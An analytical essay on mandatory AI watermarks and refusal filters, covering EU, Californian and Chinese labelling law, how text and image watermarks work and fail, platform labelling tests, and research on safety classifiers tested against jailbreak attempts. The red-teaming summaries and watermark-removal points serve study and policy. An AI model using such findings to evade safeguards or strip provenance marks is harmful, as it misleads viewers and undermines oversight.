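The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also changed who enforces it. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This should include ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The office can inspect premises and demand access to a system. It can charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities supervise most other systems.

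Article 50 also applies to deployers, which under the Act include any organisation that uses an AI system in its work. They must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

### California rewrites its law

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on the same day as Article 50. Less than two months later, the state rewrote much of it through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately.

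The original Act covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The enacted text of SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) extends it to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use. The law no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label. According to its findings, conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust.

The hidden disclosure is still required for images, video and audio, but not for text. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Minor changes, such as cropping or adjusting brightness, don't require a disclosure. Providers must still offer the free tool that reads the disclosure, or direct users to someone else's.

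California's design standard is more detailed than the European code's because it lists what the disclosure must contain. The European code requires the metadata to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and encourages naming the system. California also sets a performance requirement that the disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where technically feasible. The Act doesn't define "extraordinarily difficult" or require a test of it.

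No state agency checks the disclosure in advance. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel has to sue, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a year without the disclosure would cost:

$5,000 × 365 ≈ $1.8 million

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. California's penalty could be far higher if a court counted every unmarked image as a violation, which the Act doesn't clearly rule out.

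Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people. Falsely claiming this exemption costs $50,000 a day, ten times the ordinary penalty.

The Act also applies after a provider licenses an AI system to someone else. If the provider learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or warn the licensee. If the licensee ignores the warning, the provider must report it to the attorney general. But the provider doesn't have to monitor its licensees, so it may never learn of the alterations that would require it to act.

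### Getting the mark to the viewer

AB 853's platform duties start on 1 January 2027 and apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. According to CalMatters, these services must show users whether a file has provenance data, which AI system or camera made it, and whether it has a digital signature.

The duty covers only widely adopted specifications, so a platform probably doesn't have to look for a watermark that only one company's detector can read. If a file loses its metadata before upload, the platform may have nothing to show. The EU's code is weaker on this point, since it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata.

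Also from January 2027, websites that let Californians download AI models may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This rule is California's main attempt to regulate open-weight models, and it applies to the website rather than to anyone who downloads and alters a model.

From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default add a hidden disclosure of the manufacturer, the device and the time of recording, where technically feasible.

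### China's labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50 of the EU AI Act. AI providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata. If the content could mislead people, they must usually add a label that people can see or hear. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

A mandatory national standard sets the details. For example, the height of the characters in a picture's label must be at least 5 percent of the length of the picture's shortest side. This is a pure design standard, and an inspector could check it by measuring the picture and the characters.

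Platforms have to look for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If the label is missing but the uploader says the content is AI-generated, or the platform detects other signs of AI, the platform must add a more cautious notice. The measures also ban maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so. California dropped a similar ban on removal tools, while signatories of the European code promise not to sell or advertise them.

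China also checks more before release than California or the EU. Providers submit information about their labels when they register their algorithms with the government, and app stores must review it before listing an app. But a provider may leave off the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, as long as the provider keeps a record. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

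### Duties to refuse

California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which imitate human conversation and can sustain a relationship with a user. Since 1 January 2026, operators may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details.

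This is mostly a process standard, because the operator writes its own protocol. The referral is a specific function the chatbot must have, but the law sets no standard for how reliably it must recognise suicidal users or how often it may mistake other users for suicidal ones. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, which can't show how many suicidal users the chatbot missed.

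SB 243 has stricter rules for users the operator knows are minors. The chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law on suicide and self-harm, but the state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

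The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes comes closer to requiring a refusal filter. It followed outrage over sexual images that Grok made of people without their consent, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments didn't include the ban. The member states and the Parliament added it in March 2026, and it took effect less than nine months later.

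The ban prohibits providers from selling AI systems intended to make such images or child sexual abuse material. It covers a general image generator only if the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists possible safeguards in its introductory recitals, including refusal training, checks on users' prompts and filters on the output. It doesn't require any particular safeguard, so it is a performance standard. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or people report.

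It is unclear, though, how well the safeguards must work. The binding article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. Under the recital, state-of-the-art measures are enough if they either prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, which is easier to achieve. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law but not to override it, so a court may have to decide how many failures the law allows. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark content.

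The ban is also narrow. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people, but not cartoons or images made with consent. For dangers such as help with building weapons, the EU and California rely mainly on process standards and don't require a particular refusal filter. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

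### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fines were publicly known under Article 50 or the EU's ban on intimate images, nor any lawsuits under California's AI Transparency Act. This is unsurprising because the ban and the marking deadline for existing systems took effect only days earlier. SB 1000 also ended any earlier suit over conduct that the revised Act allows, such as failing to offer a visible label in August.

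The best-known lawsuits over chatbots and suicide don't depend on SB 243 either. In August 2025, before the law took effect, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death, relying mainly on product liability and negligence.

China has done the most to enforce its rules. Its internet regulator has announced action against apps and accounts over missing AI labels, including correction orders and removals from app stores. The announcements don't show what share of AI content is labelled. South Korea, whose labelling duty took effect in January 2026, promised companies at least a year without fines.

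Regulators responded to Grok with existing laws. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X, where people were using Grok to make the images. The investigation is under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

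## Would mandatory watermarks work?

Mandatory watermarks would partly work. They can identify much of the content that people make with the large companies' AI tools, as long as nobody tries to hide where it came from. They do little against people who want to deceive, because they can choose a tool that adds no mark or remove the mark afterwards. Watermarks also don't help viewers until a platform reads the mark and shows a label. In a September 2026 test, social media platforms labelled 61 percent of pictures and videos that came straight from AI tools. Among deepfakes already circulating in posts about subjects such as war and elections, only a third had a label.

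### A signed record attached to the file

An AI tool that follows the C2PA specification writes a short record of which program made a picture and when. It adds a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the picture's contents. It then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and stores the signed record in the picture's file.

Anyone with a C2PA reader can recalculate the hash, check the signature, and see whether the signer is on a list of trusted issuers. If somebody has changed the picture or the record without signing it again, the check fails. A valid signature shows who wrote the record and that it belongs to this picture, but not that the picture is truthful, since a photographer can sign a photograph of a staged scene.

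The provenance record is easy to lose because it is stored beside the picture data rather than in it, and a file that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary events that can remove or break the record. Many social media platforms automatically strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy.

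### A pattern in the pixels

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes three ways to add one. The simplest changes the last binary digit of some pixels' brightness values, for example from 200 to 201, a change nobody can see. Compressing the image easily destroys this watermark because it rounds off such small differences.

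A sturdier method changes the broader patterns of light and dark that compression formats use to describe an image, but it takes more computation. The third method adds the watermark while the model is generating the image. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually refine it, so a developer can put a known pattern in the noise and later test whether an image was made from it.

Metadata and watermarks have opposite strengths, which is why the EU's code generally asks for both. A C2PA record can hold a detailed history but often gets lost. A watermark survives more changes, including many screenshots, but usually tells the detector little more than which company's tool was involved. A simple calculation shows the value of having two layers. Suppose the metadata survives the trip to the viewer 30 percent of the time and the watermark 80 percent of the time, independently of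 each other:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (0.70 × 0.20) = 86%

These numbers are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence fails when someone tries to remove both layers. But in practice the two seem to fail at different times. When researchers downloaded their own test posts from social media in September 2026, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could read. Both checkers look for SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

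### Counting favoured words

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. The scheme with the easiest mathematics to follow is one that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, though it is now mostly of historical interest.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the 2023 scheme uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, then raises the scores of the favoured tokens by a fixed amount. The increase is enough to tip a choice between "cold" and "chilly", but too small to make the model write nonsense. The lists normally change from one token to the next.

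A detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts how many tokens in a passage were on them. It then compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number on the favoured list, and γ is the share expected by chance. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the chance level. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary each time, and 90 tokens are on it:

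expected by chance: 0.25 × 200 = 50

standard deviation: √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

z = (90 − 50) / 6.1 ≈ 6.5

If its tokens landed on the list independently, unmarked text would score this high in fewer than one in a billion passages. A shorter passage gives much weaker evidence. If 9 of 20 tokens are on the list, the share is still 45 percent, but z is only about 2.1, and roughly one in 25 unmarked passages of that length would score at least that high. For a given share, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as much text.

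Predictable text is hard to mark because the model has few real choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", whether or not it is on the list. Suppose 150 of the 200 tokens are as fixed as this one, and the other 50 land on the list 45 percent of the time, as before. The fixed tokens contribute about 38 hits by chance and the free ones about 22, for a total of 60 and a z of only 1.6. About 6 percent of unmarked passages would score that high.

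### The text watermarks now in use

Google has used a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, gives each a number that depends on the key and the preceding words, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. The detector recalculates the numbers for a passage and averages them. In the setting that companies report using, any single answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark, so the quality shouldn't suffer. The watermark changes only the source of the randomness, as if board game players used the digits of pi instead of dice.

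The EU's rule has increased the use of text watermarks. OpenAI had built one by 2024 but decided not to release it. In October 2026, it announced that it would add a new one, textGrain, to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Outside the EU, only business customers who ask for the watermark get it.

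Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August and applies it worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announced marking on 2 December, the day the EU's grace period for existing systems ended. Rear cameras were spreading without a mandate, but there is little sign that these companies would all have marked their text by now without the law.

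This table shows how often detectors found the watermarks in two tests. Both used detectors set to flag 1 percent of unmarked passages by mistake.

| Share of marked passages detected | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology passages, tested by OpenAI | about 80% | about 95% |
| SynthID-Text, answers to open-ended questions, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | 39% | 56% to 59% |

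The tests used different models, texts and detectors, so they don't show that textGrain is twice as good. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, because outsiders can't run a controlled comparison on the companies' own systems. As expected, both tests found that watermarks were harder to detect in predictable text. OpenAI's detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", and Nemecek and colleagues' detector did barely better than chance on computer code.

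Editing weakens the signal too. Changing a quarter of the words cut textGrain's detection rate to 17 percent. Anthropic says its mark will probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A study that the European Commission published in May 2026 called the existing techniques for text "promising", while OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes them as "early technologies with significant limitations".

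Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, most of a detector's flags can be wrong if few of the passages it checks are watermarked. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages, of which 10 came from a watermarked model, and the detector finds 80 percent of those. It will flag 8 AI passages and about 10 that students wrote themselves. If 500 of the passages came from the model, about 99 percent of the flags would be right. Automatic braking has the same problem because the events it is meant to detect are also rare.

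A detector can correctly find a watermark and still mislead its user. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise, so a mark can appear on text whose ideas and original wording came from a person. A mark on a student's essay shows that the model processed the text, but not that the student cheated. This is a good reason for developers to limit who may use their text detectors, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do, but these limits also mean that someone who receives a suspicious letter usually can't check it.

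### The backlash over quality and tracking

Anthropic's announcement provoked a backlash like the one against the seatbelt interlock, but smaller. Users complained that the watermark would ruin the model's code and secretly identify them, and the business press reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

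The complaint about quality looks largely wrong. Nemecek and colleagues generated answers to 500 questions with and without the SynthID-Text watermark, plus a second unmarked set from a different random starting point. The watermark changed the prose no more than the new starting point did. They also gave the two models 364 programming problems. On one model, 61.8 percent of the marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4 percent of the unmarked ones. On the other, the marked programs had a small but real drop in pass rate of 3.1 percentage points.

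Outsiders can't check whether a company uses watermarks to track its users. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, and Anthropic says the same of its own version. But a company that gave each customer a different key could identify whose text it was by trying each key, and outsiders would see no difference in the text. Only an auditor with access to the keys could confirm that a company doesn't do this, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that no body is accredited to carry out such an audit. Truckers' logs and car recorders gained new uses after regulators standardised them, so the worry about tracking is reasonable even if no company is doing it now.

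### How many image generators add marks?

Most image generators did not mark their output before the EU's rule applied. For their 2025 audit, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig chose 50 widely used systems from Google results, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each system, one from a harmless prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the images for metadata and watermarks and read each system's documentation.

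The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38 percent, and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, with one using both. Only four systems, or 8 percent, always put a visible label on the deepfake. Another five added a label if the user chose to have one or hadn't paid.

Eight of the ten systems from companies that had built their own models added machine-readable marks, compared with 11 of the other 40, many of which ran someone else's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provided watermarking software with some of their open models, but the researchers could not find the mark in many apps that used those models. A count of systems probably understates the share of images with a mark, since ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure app. Still, anyone who wanted an unmarked image could choose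 from at least 31 popular systems.

This audit provides a baseline but doesn't test the law. Nobody seems to have repeated it since August 2026 with a similar range of small apps, where a mandate could change the most.

### Do platforms read the marks?

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four platforms after the rule took effect. On 21 September 2026, the researchers posted 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, made with ten AI tools. They had detected machine-readable signals in 15 of the 17 files. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

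In an earlier audit, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The March figures in this table come from that audit, as quoted by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
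| YouTube | Roughly 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The rise is encouraging, especially at Instagram, but the two tests used different tools, and the second was small and run from a single account on a single day.

TikTok didn't label either of the OpenAI files and YouTube didn't label the OpenAI video, although both files carried C2PA metadata and a watermark. X didn't label the image from Meta AI. IPTC explains a similar failure in the March audit. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata field from a public standard, which Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube evidently did not.

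Platforms also removed marks that another site might have used. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, only TikTok had consistently added a signal to the file showing that it had labelled the content. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file with less information than the original.

The same study looked at what ordinary users were seeing. The researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for terms about AI and terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of them examined a random sample of 500. Among the sampled posts from searches on sensitive subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a label from the platform or the creator. Because the sample was so small, the true share of deepfakes with labels could plausibly be from about 20 to 48 percent. The researchers counted a post as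 AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

A viewer who wants to check a picture without the platform's help has to guess which company made it. OpenAI offers a free checker for images and audio, but it recognises only OpenAI's output. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six, and fooled five of them. The European code's promise to make detectors work together by February 2027 could remove the need to guess, but it would not stop the detectors from making errors.

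### Is a watermark like a seatbelt?

Unlike a seatbelt, which protects its wearer, a watermark protects other people from being misled. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician gains nothing from a watermark, and it may defeat the video's purpose. Even honest creators have a reason to avoid labels, because some studies have found that people engage less with labeled posts. AI companies also want to offer customers unmarked images. Watermarks are therefore more like pedestrian detection in automatic braking, which buyers also had little reason to pay for. This strengthens the case for a mandate, because the market alone is unlikely to supply enough watermarking.

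A watermark mandate is easier to defeat than a seat belt mandate. A driver who refuses to buckle up mostly endangers himself, and everyone else's belts still work. But if one popular generator doesn't watermark its output, anyone who wants to deceive people can use it. Developers of open-weight models can't stop people from altering their copies, so a law that binds the largest companies won't cover every tool. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Anthropic's text watermark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate".

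Seatbelts have a milder version of this problem, since the people who resist them also crash more. Labels are also less common where they matter most. They appeared on 61 percent of the test uploads and 33 percent of the deepfakes about sensitive subjects. The two rates come from different samples, so the comparison is rough. Still, nobody had tampered with the test files, while some of the people who posted the deepfakes had probably removed the marks or used tools that never added them.

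A seat belt also works without anyone else's help once the wearer has fastened it. A watermark informs the viewer only if the generator adds it, it survives, the platform looks for it and shows a label, and the viewer notices the label. On Instagram, 40 percent of the AI labels in the study's full dataset appeared only in the post's description, where few people will look. As with rear-view cameras, the probabilities of the steps multiply, so even if each of the five worked 80 percent of the time, the viewer would be informed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

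The history of seatbelts suggests a way to improve those odds, since belts did most of their good only after states required people to wear them. Europe's marking rule is similar to the duty to install belts, while California's platform duties, which begin in January 2027, are closer to belt-use laws because they require the safeguard to be used. Platforms should also be easier to police than drivers, because there are far fewer of them. If Instagram really did go from labelling 14 percent of AI uploads to most of them within six months, much of the remaining failure comes from platforms' choices rather than the limits of the technology.

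### Will people trust whatever has no label?

Labels may lead people to assume that unlabelled pictures are real. If so, a mandate that misses some fakes could make those fakes more believable. Psychologists found a similar pattern with warnings on false headlines, which they call the implied truth effect.

Experiments on AI labels give this objection some support. Rijsbosch and colleagues review several studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. But in other studies they cite, labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label, and reduced belief in true claims that came with AI-made pictures. They also cite Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who found that deepfake videos continued to influence viewers despite a warning.

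A viewer who sees no label should in fact become slightly more trusting. Suppose a share p of the realistic pictures in someone's feed are fake, and the platform labels a share c of the fakes and none of the genuine pictures. Then:

share of unlabelled pictures that are fake = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If 10 percent of the pictures on a platform are fake and the platform labels a third of the fakes, about 7 percent of the unlabelled pictures are fake. If it labels 61 percent of the fakes, about 4 percent are. Assuming that every unlabelled picture is real would therefore be a mistake, and a worse one for war footage or election videos, where labels are scarcer and people have more reason to deceive.

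Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose a label reduces belief in a labelled fake by b percentage points, and the lack of a label raises belief in an unlabelled one by h points. If fakes of both kinds reach equally many people, labels reduce total belief in fakes when:

h / b < c / (1 − c)

At 33 percent coverage, the right-hand side is about 0.5, so if a label cuts belief by 10 points, labelling helps as long as the missing label raises belief in unlabelled fakes by less than 5. At 61 percent coverage, that limit rises to about 15 points. Better coverage therefore helps both by informing more people and by leaving fewer fakes to benefit from the missing label. This calculation ignores the harm to true claims. Also, most of the studies measured reactions in an experiment rather than over months of ordinary use, during which people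 might learn that a missing label means little.

Watermarking only some AI content also has benefits that don't depend on catching people who mean to deceive. Much AI content misleads by accident, for example when someone makes a picture as a joke and a stranger later shares it as news. The creator had no reason to remove the watermark, so it may still be there. Watermarks also let platforms limit the spread of mass-produced AI videos, which mostly come from people after easy advertising money. Many of these people will use whatever popular tool is cheapest and never think about its watermark.

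Better wording could reduce the harm from missing watermarks. When OpenAI's checker finds no signal in a picture, it gives no verdict, because somebody may have removed the signal. Social media platforms generally show nothing on an unlabelled post, which leaves viewers to draw their own conclusions. A "made with AI" label also describes how someone made a picture, not whether it is misleading. An accurate AI-drawn diagram of a flood would get the label, but a real photograph of a different flood, passed off as the same one, would not.

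Signed photographs could eventually make up for some of the missing labels. If most cameras attached a valid record to every picture, a news photograph without one would deserve a closer look, no matter who made it or what tool they used. California's 2028 rule for new cameras and phones is a start. But people keep old phones for years, old photographs will never have the record, and platforms would have to stop removing it. Until then, a missing record will be little help in judging whether a picture is real.

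## Would mandatory refusal filters work?

Mandatory refusal filters would probably stop most casual misuse of AI systems that companies run on their own servers. But dangerous requests are so rare that nearly everything the filters blocked would be harmless. The filters would also do little to stop misuse of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

The closest precedent is the internet filter. For more than two decades, American schools and libraries have had to install one to receive certain federal funds.

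### Filters in libraries and schools

Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) in 2000. It applies to schools and libraries that get discounted internet access through the federal E-rate programme. They must block pictures that are obscene or show child pornography, according to the Federal Communications Commission's guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*. On computers that children use, they must also block pictures that are "harmful to minors". Staff may turn the filter off for an adult's research or other lawful use.

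The Act defines the required technology only as something that blocks or filters the forbidden material. It gives no figure for how much of that material a filter must catch or how much other material it may block.

In May 2002 a federal trial court struck down the rule for libraries in *American Library Association v. United States* (2002), because filters also blocked a lot of lawful speech. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Six of the nine justices upheld the Act, but only four of them agreed on the reasons. Those four accepted that filters block innocent pages, but said an adult need only ask a librarian to unblock a page or disable the filter. The trial court had worried that some people would be too embarrassed to ask, and the four replied that the Constitution doesn't guarantee information from a public library "without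 any risk of embarrassment".

Like automatic braking, an internet filter can miss cases and produce false positives. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured both kinds of error in their 2002 study, *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They ran searches a teenager might make, sorted the results by content, and tested seven filters on them at different settings.

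| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

At their strictest setting, filters blocked 4 more of every 100 pornographic sites than at their loosest, but also about 23 more of every 100 health sites. The setting mattered more than the brand of filter. Errors were above average for some searches about sex or homosexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay", where filters blocked about 10 percent of the health sites even at the loosest setting. Teenagers may be especially reluctant to ask a librarian to unblock those sites.

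The statistician Philip Stark later designed a test of filters on random samples of web pages, described in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*. The Justice Department commissioned it while defending a different law, which would have made commercial pornography sites check visitors' ages. The government needed to show that filters weren't a good enough alternative, so it had an interest in finding that they worked badly, but random sampling made the test hard to rig. About 1.1 percent of the pages in Google's index were adult entertainment. The last column below follows from that share and the two error rates.

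| Filter, tested on Google's index | Adult pages blocked | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked for each adult page |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 91% | 22.6% | 22 |
| CyberSitter, default | 87% | 3.6% | 3.7 |
| SafeEyes | 84% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
| Norton, custom | 42% | 0.9% | 1.9 |

The AOL filter caught slightly more adult pages than SafeEyes but blocked nearly seven times as many clean pages. Even a crude filter can look quite accurate when its target is common. Adult pages made up 14 percent of the results of the most popular searches, and among those results the AOL filter blocked only about one clean page for each adult page.

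A filter that blocks nine pages in ten also protects teenagers less than it seems to, because a teenager who wants pornography needs only one page that the filter missed, or a different device. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* describes two studies. In the first, between 17 and 77 households would have had to use a filter to keep one adolescent from seeing pornography, which means filters would have protected between 1 and 6 teenagers in every 100. Parents chose these filters, so families with them may have differed from families without them, but the gap between 1 to 6 percent of teenagers protected and 90 percent of pages blocked is very large.

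Nearly all American schools now filter the internet, and many go far beyond what CIPA requires. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) found districts blocking sex education, abortion information and suicide prevention resources for LGBTQ+ teenagers. In a national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, about 70 percent of teachers and students said filters got in the way of schoolwork. Three-quarters of teachers said students used workarounds, though this doesn't show how many students did. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) describes a Spanish class in which the filter blocked every link the teacher had chosen from the broadcaster Telemundo.

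CIPA didn't require any of this extra blocking, and some of it reflects local politics. But a school that blocks too little risks losing its discount and angering parents, while the Act has no penalty for blocking too much.

### A chip in nearly every television

The V-chip is a filter that manufacturers have to install and parents have to turn on. Since January 2000, new American televisions with screens of 13 inches or more have had to include one. The chip reads a rating sent with each programme and blocks programmes with ratings that a parent has ruled out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) explains.

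The Kaiser Family Foundation's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001) reported that 40 percent of parents owned a television with a V-chip. In the same survey, the Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) found that 53 percent of those owners didn't know they had one, and that only 36 percent of those who did know had used it:

share of all parents using it = 0.40 × 0.47 × 0.36 ≈ 7%

By 2007 the share had risen to 15 percent. Most parents who used the chip found it useful, so the device itself wasn't the main problem, but the ratings confused people. Of parents with children aged two to six, 28 percent knew that "TV-Y7" meant a programme for children of seven and over, and 13 percent thought it meant the opposite. News and sport had no ratings, so the chip couldn't block them. The FCC concluded in 2007 that the V-chip had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programmes.

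AI refusal filters mostly avoid this problem because the developer turns them on for everybody. The problem could return if a law required only an optional safeguard, such as a children's mode that parents have to find and set up.

### How an AI system declines

In refusal training, developers give the model many example requests and reward it for declining the dangerous ones and answering the rest. This training changes the model's parameters, so refusals need no extra software once the model is in use.

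*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to run alongside the main model and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones, a trade-off that carmakers also face with automatic braking.

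To train the classifiers, the researchers first wrote down which content to allow and which to restrict. They allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. They then had a language model produce examples of both, which they translated and rephrased to add variety. Without the list of permitted content, a classifier may learn to block anything that mentions a chemical.

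### Ninety-five dangerous requests and fifty thousand harmless ones

Suppose people send an AI system 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others:

dangerous requests stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only about one blocked request in 527 is dangerous, even though both error rates look low. Catching the five dangerous requests that the filter misses would barely change that figure. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.05 percent would reduce their number to about 5,000, and one blocked request in 54 would then be dangerous.

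Whether this is a good trade depends on the danger. Annoying five hundred users may be justified if it stops one person from getting real help with a nerve agent, but not if it only stops one rude poem. The annoyance is also uneven, since a nurse, a chemistry teacher or a security engineer will trip the filter far more often than someone planning a holiday.

The figure of 100 dangerous requests in 10 million is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real number. The 95 percent is a rate per request, and the example doesn't account for people who ask more than once because they are determined to get an answer. A developer can suspend accounts that keep triggering the filter, but this requires keeping records of what people ask.

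### What the filters achieve and cost

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on attempts to get chemical-weapons information, using types of attempt they had excluded from the training data. With refusal training alone, the system declined 14 percent of them. With the classifiers added, it declined more than 95 percent. The attempts were designed to get past safeguards, so the 14 percent doesn't mean the model usually answered plain requests for help with a weapon.

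The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power, which is expensive for a company with millions of users. An earlier version was tougher but refused far too many harmless requests. The team offered up to $15,000 to people who could defeat that version, but nobody got full answers to all ten test questions in more than 3,000 hours of trying.

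A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that reduced both the extra computation and the wrongful refusals. It first runs a check on every exchange that takes very little computation, using signals from inside the main model. It sends only the suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation. The first check can be allowed many false alarms because it never refuses a request itself.

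The new system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic in a trial that recorded what it would have blocked without blocking it. Computing costs were 40 times lower than for a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, which had itself cost about 50 percent more than the older pair. Combining the two papers' figures gives a rough estimate of the remaining cost:

23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%

The new system was also harder to defeat than the others the team tested. Cost is no longer a strong objection to mandating filters, at least for large companies and for a narrow subject such as weapons of mass destruction. A small company that runs someone else's model may not have the staff or data to build a comparable filter, and would probably have to buy one.

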